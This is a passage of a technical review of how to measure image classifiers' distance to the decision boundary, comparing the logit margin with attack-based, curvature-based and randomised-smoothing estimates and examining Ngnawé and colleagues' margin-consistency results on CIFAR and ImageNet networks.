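Gradient masking could also make the logit margin look like a better substitute for the input margin than it is. Images with larger logit margins tend to have weaker loss gradients, so an attack that follows the gradient is more likely to fail or overshoot on them. The measured distances would then rise with the logit margin even if the true distances did not. A fair comparison of the two rankings needs an attack that does not depend on the size of the loss gradient.

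No single attack is always the strongest. For one combination of network and ε in Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ tests, FAB with 100 restarts left robust accuracy 17.1 points higher than the best attack did. AutoAttack, described earlier, runs several attacks for this reason.

### Estimates from slope and curvature

Dividing the logit margin by a local Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound on the distance, but L is hard to find. CLEVER, the method in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates L by computing gradients at many random points near the image and using extreme value statistics to estimate the largest gradient in the region. The result is a true lower bound only if that estimate is high enough. For example, the gap 1 − t − 2t² starts at 1 and reaches zero at t = 0.5. If the steepest slope were estimated from samples as only 1.4, the supposed lower bound would be 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71,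 which is beyond the boundary.

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, replaced the sampling with a measurement of curvature. Their Quad-CLEVER score uses the gap g, the length b of its gradient, and its curvature κ in the direction of steepest descent. At distance r in that direction, the gap is roughly g − br + ½κr². This expression first reaches zero at:

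r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

With no curvature, the formula reduces to the simple estimate g/b. Both example gaps have g = 1 and b = 1. The formula gives a distance of 1.67 for the gap with κ = 0.48 and 0.5 for the one with κ = −4. It is exact here because both gaps are quadratic. When 2κg is greater than b², the fitted curve turns upwards before it reaches zero, so the formula has no solution. Computing the score takes one gradient and one Hessian-vector product, which gives the curvature in a chosen direction without computing it in all the others.

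Xu and colleagues applied the score to pedestrian detectors, where g compares the detector's confidence that it has found a person with the threshold for reporting one. They ranked images by score and by the number of steps an attack needed to make the detector miss a person. For the PGD attack, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.98 on one collection of images and 0.92 on another. For another attack, TOG, it was 0.61 and 0.70. The PGD result is good evidence that the score tracks distance, because each step had a fixed size of 0.005, so the number of steps should roughly follow the distance. But Xu and colleagues did not compare the score with plain g/b, so it's unclear how much the curvature term helps. They also don't present the score as a certified distance.

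### Following a single direction

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, wanted to use the input margin as a confidence score for detecting wrong predictions. They found that detection depended little on how accurately the distance was estimated, so they designed two faster methods, RR-BS and RR-Fast.

Both methods search along one direction d, which they get by computing the gradient of the training loss as if the predicted class were correct and keeping only its signs. Each entry of d is +1 or −1, so the change td has an ℓ∞ size of t. For a linear classifier with two classes, d gives the shortest way to the boundary. With more classes, the gradient combines the directions towards all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities, so d may not give the shortest way to any of them.

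RR-BS doubles t until the prediction changes. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest t that left the prediction unchanged and the smallest that changed it, until its budget runs out. The upper end of the final interval is the size of a change that changes the prediction, so it is an upper bound on the input margin. RR-BS needs 25 forward passes but only one backward pass, because the direction stays fixed.

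RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line prediction for every logit. Let sₖ be the rate at which the logit of class k changes along d. RR-Fast estimates this rate from a single step of 0.01:

sₖ ≈ (fₖ(x + 0.01d) − fₖ(x)) / 0.01

One forward pass at x + 0.01d gives the slopes of all the logits. In total, RR-Fast needs one backward pass and two forward passes, including the one that makes the prediction.

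The predicted class i and a rival j tie when

fᵢ(x) + t·sᵢ = fⱼ(x) + t·sⱼ

Collecting the terms in t gives the crossing point:

tⱼ = (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / (sⱼ − sᵢ)

The numerator can't be negative, because i has the highest logit. If the rival's logit is rising relative to the predicted class's, the denominator is positive and tⱼ is where the two lines are predicted to cross. Otherwise, the lines never cross in this direction and tⱼ is infinite. RR-Fast returns the smallest tⱼ.

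In equation 8 of Yan and Weng's paper, the denominator has the opposite sign, sᵢ − sⱼ, and negative results count as infinite. An example shows that this can't be right. Suppose the logits are 3.0, 2.4 and 1.0 and their slopes are −10, 5 and 0. The derived formula gives 0.6/15 = 0.04 for the second class and 2.0/10 = 0.2 for the third. The smaller value, 0.04, is the estimated distance, or about 10 brightness levels. At that distance the two leading logits are both 2.6, as they should be at the boundary. The printed formula gives −0.04 and −0.2, which both count as infinite, so the image appears impossible to attack. This is probably a misprint rather than a coding mistake, since the paper's measurements show RR-Fast performing about as well as much slower methods.

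For the runner-up class, the numerator of tⱼ is the logit margin, so RR-Fast uses its extra passes to compute the denominator, the rate at which the gap closes. If that rate were the same for every image and the runner-up's logit were always the first to reach the predicted class's, RR-Fast and the logit margin would rank images identically.

The step of 0.01 can be too long to measure this rate well. Yan and Weng found that correctly classified images in one ordinary ResNet-18 had a median distance to the boundary of 0.0009. Most of a 0.01 step from an image at that distance lies beyond the boundary. If the gap falls steeply at first and then levels off, the average slope over the step is too gentle, so the estimated distance is too large.

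Yan and Weng timed the methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28, a larger network:

| Method | Images per second | Speed relative to FAB |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.0 | 0.34 |
| FAB | 17.7 | 1 |
| RR-BS | 59.6 | 3.37 |
| RR-Fast | 824.7 | 46.5 |
| Highest softmax probability | 952.4 | 54 |

Speeds like these depend heavily on the implementation. DeepFool was the slowest method here, although Croce and Hein found it much faster than FAB. The last row also understates the speed of a score computed directly from the model's outputs. Yan and Weng adjusted each image before computing its softmax probability, and that adjustment takes a backward pass that the logit margin doesn't need. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, RR-Fast takes about four times as much as the prediction alone. Yan and Weng judged all these methods by how well the methods found wrong predictions,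 not by how accurately they measured distance. RR-Fast came close to FAB at finding wrong predictions.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary for a modified version of the classifier, called the smoothed classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the network on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common class. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much.

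Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. Park and colleagues give the bound that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If p is above ½, no change with an ℓ2 size of up to R can alter the smoothed decision, where:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius R is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99.

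This two-class bound assumes the worst case, in which one other class has all the remaining probability. The radius then depends only on p and always rises with it, so confidence and certified distance rank images identically. But confidence here is the fraction of noisy copies assigned to the predicted class, not the softmax probability from one forward pass. The certified distance is also a lower bound, and the smoothed classifier's true distances may rank the images differently. The bound does not constrain the original network's input margins.

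Most of the computation goes into estimating p. The method uses a lower bound on p that holds with high probability and depends on the number of copies. If the bound is allowed to fail one time in a thousand, the largest radius the method can certify at σ = 0.25 is about 0.80 with 10,000 copies, even if they all agree. With 100,000 copies it is about 0.95. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used up to 100,000 copies, which took about 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

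### Learning to predict the certified radius

In RRISE, Park and colleagues do the sampling in advance. They first recorded how the network voted on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. They then retrained the final layer of a copy of the network to predict these vote shares from the clean image. In use, one forward pass gives a predicted top share q. Ngnawé and colleagues' pseudo-margin, a learned approximation of the input margin, also moves computation to training.

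Because q can be too high, Park and colleagues measured the overestimate on a separate set of images for which they also sampled the real votes. They chose an offset δ large enough to cover the overestimate on most of these images and calculated the radius as σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). When q − δ is above ½, the guarantee covers both the radius and the predicted class, which must match the smoothed classifier's.

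The guarantee holds with a chosen probability for a new image from the same source. In the main experiments this was 75%, so up to a quarter of the results could be wrong. Because the 75% is an average over images, the failures could be concentrated among the difficult ones. A stricter guarantee needs a larger offset δ and gives smaller radii. For CIFAR-10, lowering the failure rate from 25% to 1% raised δ from 0.02 to 0.40. Because q can't exceed 1, this reduced the largest possible radius from 0.51 to 0.063.

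Park and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct prediction and a positive certified radius. RRISE reached 70.26% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.88% for sampling 10,000 copies of every test image. Of the four image collections, CIFAR-100 had the largest gap, with 33.91% for RRISE and 34.75% for sampling.

However, these figures seem to leave out the offset δ. The reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 33.91% at every failure rate, even where δ is 0.76. A share is at most 1, so subtracting 0.76 always leaves less than ½, and by the paper's definition the certified accuracy there should be zero. In the main experiments, the omission matters little for CIFAR-10, where δ is only 0.02, but on CIFAR-100 δ is 0.16, and the true certified accuracy is probably lower than reported.

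Preparing RRISE for CIFAR-10 took about 500 million forward passes. It has to process about 50,000 images before its total compute falls below that of full sampling, and roughly 200,000 before it falls below that of methods that stop sampling early. If the images it processes start to differ from those used to set δ, the guarantee no longer applies.

The table below lists the extra work each method needs for one image, beyond the forward pass that makes the prediction.

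| Method | Result | Extra work per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | A score, not a distance | None | None |
| RR-Fast | Estimate | 1 backward and 1 forward pass | None |
| Quad-CLEVER | Estimate | 1 gradient and 1 Hessian-vector product | None |
| CLEVER | Estimated lower bound | Gradients at many sampled points | None |
| RR-BS | Upper bound | 1 backward and 24 forward passes | The distance is no larger |
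| DeepFool | Upper bound | Gradients for all classes at every step | The distance is no larger |
| FAB | Upper bound | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per round, plus 3 forward passes per restart | The distance is no larger |
| RRISE | Lower bound for the smoothed classifier | 1 forward pass, after hundreds of millions in preparation | Holds for a chosen share of images, 75% in the main tests |
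| Randomised smoothing | Lower bound for the smoothed classifier | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes | Holds with a chosen probability |
| Exact verification | Exact distance, up to rounding | Seconds to hours, growing exponentially in the worst case | Complete if the solver finishes |

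## When the logit margin ranks inputs by their distance to the boundary

The logit margin takes no extra work to compute, but it is a score rather than a distance to the boundary. A score is enough to flag brittle decisions if it ranks inputs in the same order as their distances do and there is a suitable cutoff. Ngnawé and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition and proved that it is necessary and sufficient for flagging brittle decisions perfectly.

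### Margin consistency

Write D(x) for the input margin of x and G(x) for its logit margin. A network is margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂:

D(x₁) ≤ D(x₂) if and only if G(x₁) ≤ G(x₂)

The condition also applies with the two inputs swapped, so inputs at equal distances must have equal logit margins. The logit margin must therefore be a strictly increasing function of the input margin, but any such function will do. If the logit margin were proportional to the square root of the distance, the network would still be margin-consistent, even though an input with twice the logit margin of another would be four times as far from the boundary.

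The input margin and the logit margin are both zero at the decision boundary. Away from it, a larger logit margin doesn't necessarily mean a larger input margin. But some networks are margin-consistent, meaning that both margins rank inputs in the same order. In a two-class linear classifier, for example, the input margin is the logit margin divided by a constant.

Kendall's τ between the two margins measures how close a network comes to this ideal on a set of test images.

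### The theorem and its proof

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every finite collection of inputs and every ε, some cutoff λ on the logit margin perfectly separates the non-robust inputs from the robust ones. The inputs with a logit margin of at most λ are then exactly those with an input margin of at most ε.

To prove that a margin-consistent network always has such a cutoff, choose a collection and an ε, and then:

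1. Among the non-robust inputs, take the one with the largest input margin and call it x₀.
2. Set λ = G(x₀).
3. Every non-robust input x has D(x) ≤ D(x₀), because x₀ has the largest input margin among them. Every robust input has D(x) > ε ≥ D(x₀). So x is non-robust exactly when D(x) ≤ D(x₀).
4. By margin consistency, D(x) ≤ D(x₀) exactly when G(x) ≤ G(x₀), which is λ.

If every input in the collection is robust, there is no x₀ to choose. The published proof omits this case, but any λ below the smallest logit margin works.

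The converse is that a network without margin consistency lacks a perfect cutoff for some collection and some ε. Two inputs are enough to show this:

| Input | Input margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/255 | 3 |
| B | 10/255 | 1 |

At ε = 8/255, A is non-robust and B is robust. A cutoff of 3 or more flags both inputs, and a cutoff below 3 misses A. The same problem occurs for any pair in which the input closer to the boundary has a logit margin at least as large as the other's. If ε equals the smaller input margin, only the closer input is non-robust, and any cutoff that flags it also flags the other.

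This argument omits one way for a network to be inconsistent: two inputs could have equal input margins but different logit margins. At any ε, both would be robust or both non-robust, so a cutoff for these two alone always exists. Ngnawé and colleagues' proof doesn't address this case, but it is easy to cover. Moving the input with the larger logit margin slightly towards its nearest boundary makes it the closer of the two. Because the logits change continuously, its logit margin is still the larger one if the move is small enough. The result is a reversed pair like A and B. This repair relies on the definition covering every possible input. On a fixed set of test images, a cutoff can be perfect at every ε even if some images at equal distances have different logit margins.

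### What the theorem leaves open

Separating robust from non-robust inputs at a single ε requires less than margin consistency. Every non-robust input must have a smaller logit margin than every robust one, but the order within each group doesn't matter. Suppose four images have input margins of 2, 6, 10 and 14 brightness levels and logit margins of 1.5, 0.5, 4 and 3. At ε = 8/255, a logit-margin cutoff of 2 separates the two groups perfectly, although two of the six pairs are reversed and τ is only 0.33. A reversed pair rules out a perfect cutoff only when ε falls between its two input margins, as it does here at 4/255 and 12/255.

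For the same reason, a high τ doesn't guarantee that the logit margin flags non-robust images well at the chosen ε. For example, a set of 100 images might contain only one non-robust image, the one closest to the boundary. If that image has the highest logit margin and the other 99 are in the correct order, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are reversed and τ is 0.96, but the AUROC, with non-robust images as the positive cases, is zero.

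Ngnawé and colleagues infer from the theorem that the degree of margin consistency should determine how well the logit margin detects non-robust inputs. This is reasonable if the reversed pairs are spread fairly evenly, and it broadly matches their experiments. But the theorem covers only perfect consistency and perfect separation, so it doesn't prove anything about networks with imperfect consistency.

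The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find λ. It derives λ from the non-robust input with the largest input margin, and finding that input requires the distances that the logit margin was supposed to replace. Ngnawé and colleagues instead attack a small random sample, such as 500 of 10,000 test images, to estimate its input margins. They then choose the cutoff that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy and apply it to the remaining images without attacking them.

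Each network needs its own cutoff. To catch 95% of the non-robust CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, one network needed a cutoff of 1.20 and another 11.04. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the logits, which affects neither the decisions nor the ranking.

The theorem also does not show how to recognise a margin-consistent network. None of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested reached τ = 1, though many exceeded 0.7. To explain why the two rankings agree this closely, the researchers followed the distance to the boundary from the image through the features to the logits.

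### From image distance to feature distance

Let x′ be the point on the decision boundary closest to the image x. Ngnawé and colleagues' hypothesis is that the feature extractor h behaves locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances, up to a scale factor κ:

‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

They require this at least for directions perpendicular to the boundary. If h(x′) is also the closest point to h(x) on the boundary in feature space, the input margin equals κ times the feature margin. The two margins then rank all images identically, provided κ is the same for every image.

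Without a common scale, the ranking can fail even if the extractor preserves relative distances perfectly around each image. Suppose the extractor multiplies the size of every change by 100 near one image and by 300 near another. If the first image is 0.02 from the boundary and the second is 0.01, their feature distances are 2 and 3, which reverses their order.

A feature extractor can't preserve distances in every direction if it outputs fewer features than the image has pixel values. A standard ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, so some changes to the image must leave the features almost unchanged. The hypothesis can still hold if those changes move the image along the boundary rather than towards it.

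If h preserves distances only in some directions, however, h(x′) may not be the closest boundary point in feature space. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that it is the closest because a local isometry is one-to-one, but this argument requires h to preserve distances in all directions. The closest boundary point may also be one that no image produces. ReLU features, for instance, can't be negative, but the closest point on the flat boundary may have negative coordinates. The feature margin can therefore be smaller than the feature distance ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, but it can't be larger, because h(x′) lies on the boundary.

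The hypothesis is stronger than necessary in one respect. Margin consistency requires only that the order of the inputs is preserved, so the scale could change steadily with distance from the boundary.

We have little reason to expect ordinary training to produce an isometry. *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness* (2022) reports that training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, usually distorts distances between data points, both within and between classes. Adding a loss term that preserves distances within each class made a handwritten-digit classifier more resistant to attack. That work concerns distances between images of the same class, so it is only indirect evidence about distances to the boundary.

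### Evidence from nineteen networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested their explanation on 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They used the FAB attack to find a nearby boundary point x′ for each test image, then compared the image distance (the input margin), the feature distance and the logit margin. Across the networks, τ ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 between input margin and feature distance, and from 0.46 to 0.82 between feature distance and logit margin. The table gives τ for six of the networks, with the paper's labels. Its last column replaces the logit margin with the exact feature margin.

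| Network | Input margin and feature distance | Feature distance and logit margin | Input margin and logit margin | Input margin and feature margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD10 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| PA20 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 | – |
| MD0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TR0 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| XU80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| DI0 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

XU80 and DI0 have by far the weakest agreement between input margin and logit margin, and in both networks the feature distance also agrees poorly with both margins. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. But τ compares only the order of the distances, so even a high value would not show that κ is constant. Ngnawé and colleagues say only that the correlations "may be due to" local isometry.

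PA20 fits the explanation less well. Its two margins agree with each other better than either agrees with the feature distance. If the margins were connected only through the feature distance, with independent errors on each side, their agreement with each other should be the weakest of the three. It is the strongest in five of the 19 networks. One possible reason is that the features also move sideways, parallel to the boundary, on the way from x to x′. This movement adds to the feature distance without closing the logit gap, which would make the feature distance a noisier measure than the logit margin it is supposed to explain.

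### From feature margin to logit margin

The feature margin divides each logit gap by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, so the feature and logit margins rank inputs in the same order if all these distances are equal. The equidistance assumption is that they are equal, across 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and 4,950 in CIFAR-100.

The weight vectors of a real network are not exactly equidistant, but a moderate spread does limited harm. If every distance lies between c and C, then:

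G(x)/C ≤ feature margin of x ≤ G(x)/c

The lower limit holds because every gap is at least G(x) and every divisor is at most C. The upper limit holds because the feature margin can't exceed the distance to the boundary with the runner-up class, whose gap is G(x). The logit margin and the feature margin can therefore rank two inputs differently only if the larger logit margin is at most C/c times the smaller. If the largest distance between weight vectors is 20% more than the smallest, an input with a logit margin of 3 always has a larger feature margin than one with a logit margin of 2.

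Ngnawé and colleagues measured the effect by computing the exact feature margin for 26 networks. In AD10, using it instead of the logit margin raised τ with the input margin from 0.82 to 0.84. The gain was between 0 and 0.04 in the 13 CIFAR-10 networks, and τ changed by at most 0.01 in the 13 CIFAR-100 networks. DI0 had the largest gain, but its τ rose only from 0.28 to 0.32, so unequal weight vectors explain little of that network's poor agreement.

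Ngnawé and colleagues call the overall effect negligible. That is fair for τ, but the effect on false alarms can be larger. With non-robust inputs as the positive cases, using the exact feature margin lowered FPR@95 in TR0 from 30.9% to 25.7%, or about a sixth fewer false alarms.

They prefer the logit margin partly because finding the smallest of many scaled gaps takes longer, by their account up to a second instead of microseconds. However, the distances between weight vectors are fixed once training ends, so a user can compute and store them in advance. For ImageNet's thousand classes, each image then needs 999 subtractions and divisions, far less arithmetic than the forward pass. The feature margin, like the logit margin, therefore adds little computation for anyone with access to the network's last layer.

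Close agreement between the feature margin and the logit margin does not establish margin consistency. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to networks that sort microscope slides of lung cancer into subtypes. They report τ values of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for the alignment between features and logits, and take them as confirmation of margin consistency. But these values don't show whether either margin ranks slides by the size of the image change needed to reverse a decision. A network could have perfectly equidistant weight vectors, and hence a τ of 1 by this measure, while its feature extractor failed to preserve the distances between images. Neural collapse, in which very long training draws each class's features towards a single point, pushes a network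 towards this combination.

### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

A Lipschitz constant gives a more familiar link between logit margins and distances. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the link to compute guaranteed distances for large networks and to train networks with larger guarantees. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a general form. Suppose the whole list of logits never changes by more than L times the change in the image, with both changes measured by the same ℓp size. The decision then withstands any change up to:

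G(x) / (L × 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The extra factor is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. If L is known, this guarantee takes only one forward pass.

Even when L is the same for every input, such guarantees can rank inputs in the wrong order, as A and B show. For simplicity, let L bound the logit gap directly, so that G(x) ≤ L × D(x), and suppose L = 400. Both inputs satisfy this bound. For A, 400 × 2/255 is about 3.1, which is more than its logit margin of 3. For B, 400 × 10/255 is about 15.7, well above its logit margin of 1. The guaranteed distances G(x)/L are about 1.9/255 for A and 0.6/255 for B. Both guarantees are true, but A's is three times as large even though B is five times as far from the boundary.

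Ngnawé and colleagues make the same point in general terms for a Lipschitz feature extractor. Brau and colleagues observe that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, apart from attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant. If a finite constant were enough for margin consistency, all such networks would be margin-consistent, and DI0 could not have a τ as low as 0.28.

Limiting only how much the feature extractor can stretch distances has the same weakness. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) proves that if the extractor never increases ℓ2 distances, the feature margin is a lower bound on the ℓ2 input margin. But the extractor may still shrink distances by different factors for different images, so the bound can be much tighter for some images than for others. An isometry prevents both stretching and uneven shrinking because it preserves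 distances.

What a Lipschitz bound lacks is a minimum. Dividing the logit margin by the input margin gives the average rate at which the gap closes on the way to the nearest boundary point. This rate is 382.5 per unit of distance for A and 25.5 for B. Suppose that for every input the rate is at least a and at most b. If x₂ is more than b/a times as far from the boundary as x₁, then:

G(x₂) ≥ a × D(x₂) > b × D(x₁) ≥ G(x₁)

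so the logit margin ranks them correctly. For A and B, b/a is 15, and their distances differ only fivefold, so this condition does not rule out a reversal. If all the rates in a network were within a factor of 1.5 of each other, only inputs whose distances differed by 50% or less could change places. With equal rates for all inputs, the network would be exactly margin-consistent.

Some classifiers aim for equal rates by design. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which in the two-class case produce a single score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The score's gradient has an ℓ2 length of exactly 1, whereas an ordinary Lipschitz bound only keeps it from being longer. The size of the score is then the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) adds that the gradient gives the shortest path there, so a single step as long as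 the size of the score reaches the boundary. Adversarial training imposes no such condition on the gradient, so measurements are needed to tell whether it makes the rates similar enough for a useful flag.

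## How well the free flag finds brittle decisions in robustly trained models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the logit margin as a flag on 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They took most from RobustBench's public collection and trained five smaller ones themselves. Most of the 32 are convolutional networks of various sizes, and three are transformers.

For each network, the FAB attack searched for the smallest change to each of the 10,000 test images that would alter the prediction, with no limit on the change's size. The size of the smallest change it found was the image's input margin, and an image counted as non-robust if this margin was at most 8/255. The flag was meant to identify these images from the logit margin alone.

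Because FAB can overstate distances, Ngnawé and colleagues compared its results with AutoAttack's. For each network, they calculated the share of images classified correctly with an estimated input margin above 8/255, which should equal the robust accuracy. This share differed from AutoAttack's figure by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. The comparison checks totals rather than individual images' distances, and it covers only correct predictions.

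### Detection results

In 30 of the 32 networks, τ between the input margin and the logit margin was between 0.68 and 0.85. With non-robust images as the positive cases, AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98, and FPR@95 between 12% and 33%. The other two networks, XU80 and DI0, had an FPR@95 above 80%, so a flag that caught 95% of their non-robust images would also flag most of the robust ones.

For each test, the table lists the networks with the best and worst AUROC and a typical one. It also includes MR0, the worst CIFAR-10 network apart from the two exceptions.

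| Test | Network | τ | AUROC | FPR@95 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | AD10 (best) | 0.82 | 0.979 | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| | ZH0 (typical) | 0.75 | 0.959 | 24.9% | 53.1% |
| | MR0 (third worst) | 0.68 | 0.930 | 29.8% | 39.1% |
| | DI0 (worst) | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | RA11 (best) | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| | CU81 (typical) | 0.83 | 0.974 | 15.6% | 39.2% |
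| | HE1 (worst) | 0.74 | 0.944 | 30.4% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | RA102 (best) | 0.80 | 0.990 | 5.5% | 76.2% |
| | SE102 (typical) | 0.72 | 0.971 | 13.3% | 74.4% |
| | AU02 (worst) | 0.69 | 0.956 | 19.3% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | WOI0 (best) | 0.78 | 0.963 | 25.7% | 26.2% |
| | SAI1 (typical) | 0.74 | 0.950 | 24.9% | 35.0% |
| | SSI0 (worst) | 0.63 | 0.910 | 36.5% | 48.1% |

The ℓ2 test covered ten networks at ε = 0.5, and none of them failed the way XU80 and DI0 did. The ImageNet test covered five networks at ε = 4/255, but only 1,000 images. If about 300 of those images are robust, an FPR@95 of 25% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between WOI0 and SAI1 is well within sampling error. The evidence that SSI0 has a higher false alarm rate is stronger. SSI0 is the only transformer-based network of the five, but one network isn't enough to tell whether that is the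 reason.

A network's robust accuracy gives little indication of how well the flag will work. Ngnawé and colleagues found that τ did not depend on robust accuracy. XU80 has a robust accuracy of 63.9%, well above AD10's 51.1%, but its τ is only 0.43. On CIFAR-100, a network with 19.0% robust accuracy has the same τ as one with 39.2%.

Even τ is only a rough guide to the number of false alarms. The CIFAR-10 networks WA80 and TR0 both have a τ of 0.74, but their FPR@95 values are 17.6% and 30.9%. These can differ because τ also counts reversed pairs that don't affect the flag.

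### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a network with an FPR@95 of 13%, close to AD10's, receives 10,000 inputs, of which 4,000 are brittle and 6,000 robust. A cutoff that catches 95% of the brittle inputs flags 3,800 and misses 200. It also flags 13% of the robust inputs, which is 780 false alarms. Brittle inputs therefore make up 83% of the 4,580 flagged inputs and 3.7% of the 5,420 unflagged ones.

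At the typical CIFAR-10 rate of about 25%, the same cutoff rule would give 1,500 false alarms, and 72% of the flagged inputs would be brittle.

The assumption of 4,000 brittle inputs is realistic for AD10. AD10 classifies 80.2% of the test images correctly and 51.1% robustly, so 29.2% are correct but brittle. The 19.8% that it gets wrong may be brittle or stable, so the total share of brittle images is between 29% and 49%.

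The share of brittle inputs will differ for other networks and inputs. In the next table, the catch rate stays at 95% and the false alarm rate at 13%, and only the number of brittle inputs changes.

| Brittle inputs in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Brittle share of flagged inputs | Brittle share of unflagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 6,650 | 350 | 390 | 94% | 12% |
| 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 | 780 | 83% | 3.7% |
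| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 1,170 | 45% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 1,287 | 7% | 0.06% |

If brittle inputs are rare, most flags are false alarms, but an unflagged input is very likely to be robust. If they are common, a flag is nearly always right, but an unflagged input is less likely to be robust.

The share of brittle decisions also matters when interpreting the ℓ2 results. RA102's FPR@95 of 5.5% is less than half of AD10's, but RA102 also has fewer brittle decisions, between 14% and 24% of the test images. With 2,000 brittle inputs in 10,000, RA102 would raise about 440 false alarms, and 81% of its flags would be correct. With 4,000 brittle inputs, about the same share of AD10's flags would be correct.

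Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the flag to decide which inputs should get a more thorough attack or formal verification. In the example with 4,000 brittle inputs, attacking only the flagged inputs would avoid 54% of the attacks and identify most of the false alarms, but the 200 brittle inputs that the flag missed would never be attacked.

### Setting the cutoff

Each network needs its own cutoff, so the user has to attack a random sample of inputs, find the non-robust ones, and choose the logit margin that 95% of them fall below.

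The precision of this cutoff depends on how many brittle inputs the sample contains. If 200 of 500 sampled inputs are brittle, the cutoff leaves out the ten brittle inputs with the largest logit margins. The catch rate on new inputs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it will usually be between 92% and 98%. With 50 brittle inputs, the standard error is about 3 points. With five, the user can't set a meaningful 95% cutoff and needs a larger sample.

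The user also has to choose ε. FAB returns a distance, not just whether an attack of one size succeeds, so the same sample can provide a cutoff for any ε. Ngnawé and colleagues plotted AUROC against ε for AD10 and RA11 and found that the logit margin remained a good substitute for the input margin at various values of ε. But these two networks have the highest AUROC at 8/255 in their collections, so others may do worse.

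When ε is below 2/255 or above 16/255, the numbers of robust and non-robust images become very unequal. The paper reports few or no positive cases above 32/255, but this must be a slip for negative cases (robust images), because a larger ε makes more images non-robust.

A smaller ε therefore limits the flag to decisions that an even smaller change could reverse, and there are fewer of these. Even if AUROC stays the same, a larger share of the flags will then be false alarms, as in the lower rows of the table above.

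### Estimating robust accuracy from a small sample

The flag can also reduce the cost of evaluating a whole network. Measuring robust accuracy normally requires an attack on every correctly classified test image. Ngnawé and colleagues attack only a sample and use the logit margin for the rest:

1. Choose n test images at random, for example 500 out of 10,000.
2. Run FAB on these to estimate their input margins, and label each image as non-robust if its margin is at most ε.
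3. Calculate the sample's robust accuracy.
4. Consider the logit-margin cutoffs that catch at least 80% of the non-robust images in the sample. Choose the cutoff λ for which the share of images that are correct and have a logit margin above λ is closest to the robust accuracy from step 3.
5. Report the share of all test images that are correct and have a logit margin above λ.

Step 5 needs the true labels. Without labels, the same approach can estimate the share of non-robust inputs, but not robust accuracy.

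A cutoff that catches 95% of the non-robust images would usually be the wrong choice for estimating robust accuracy. In the example with 4,000 brittle inputs, it flags 4,580, so it would overestimate the brittle share by almost 6 points. The estimate is right when the numbers of misses and false alarms are equal, because they cancel out. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't show that the flag is right about individual images.

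Ngnawé and colleagues compared their estimates with the AutoAttack figures, averaging the error over ten random samples of each size. For most networks, the average error was below 2 points with 300 or more attacked images. It was much larger for XU80 and DI0.

This is less impressive than it seems, because the sample alone already gives an estimate of robust accuracy. If a network's true robust accuracy is 50%, its robust accuracy measured on 300 random images will be off by about 2.3 points on average, and on 500 images by about 1.8. Ngnawé and colleagues do not report how much their method improves on this estimate.

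A rough calculation suggests a moderate improvement. The method corrects for samples with too many or too few images with large logit margins, so the remaining sampling error comes only from images on which the flag and the attack disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the images, the standard error is about √(d/n). With d = 10% and n = 500, this is 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the simple estimate. Without the logit margin, the same precision would require attacking about 1,250 images.

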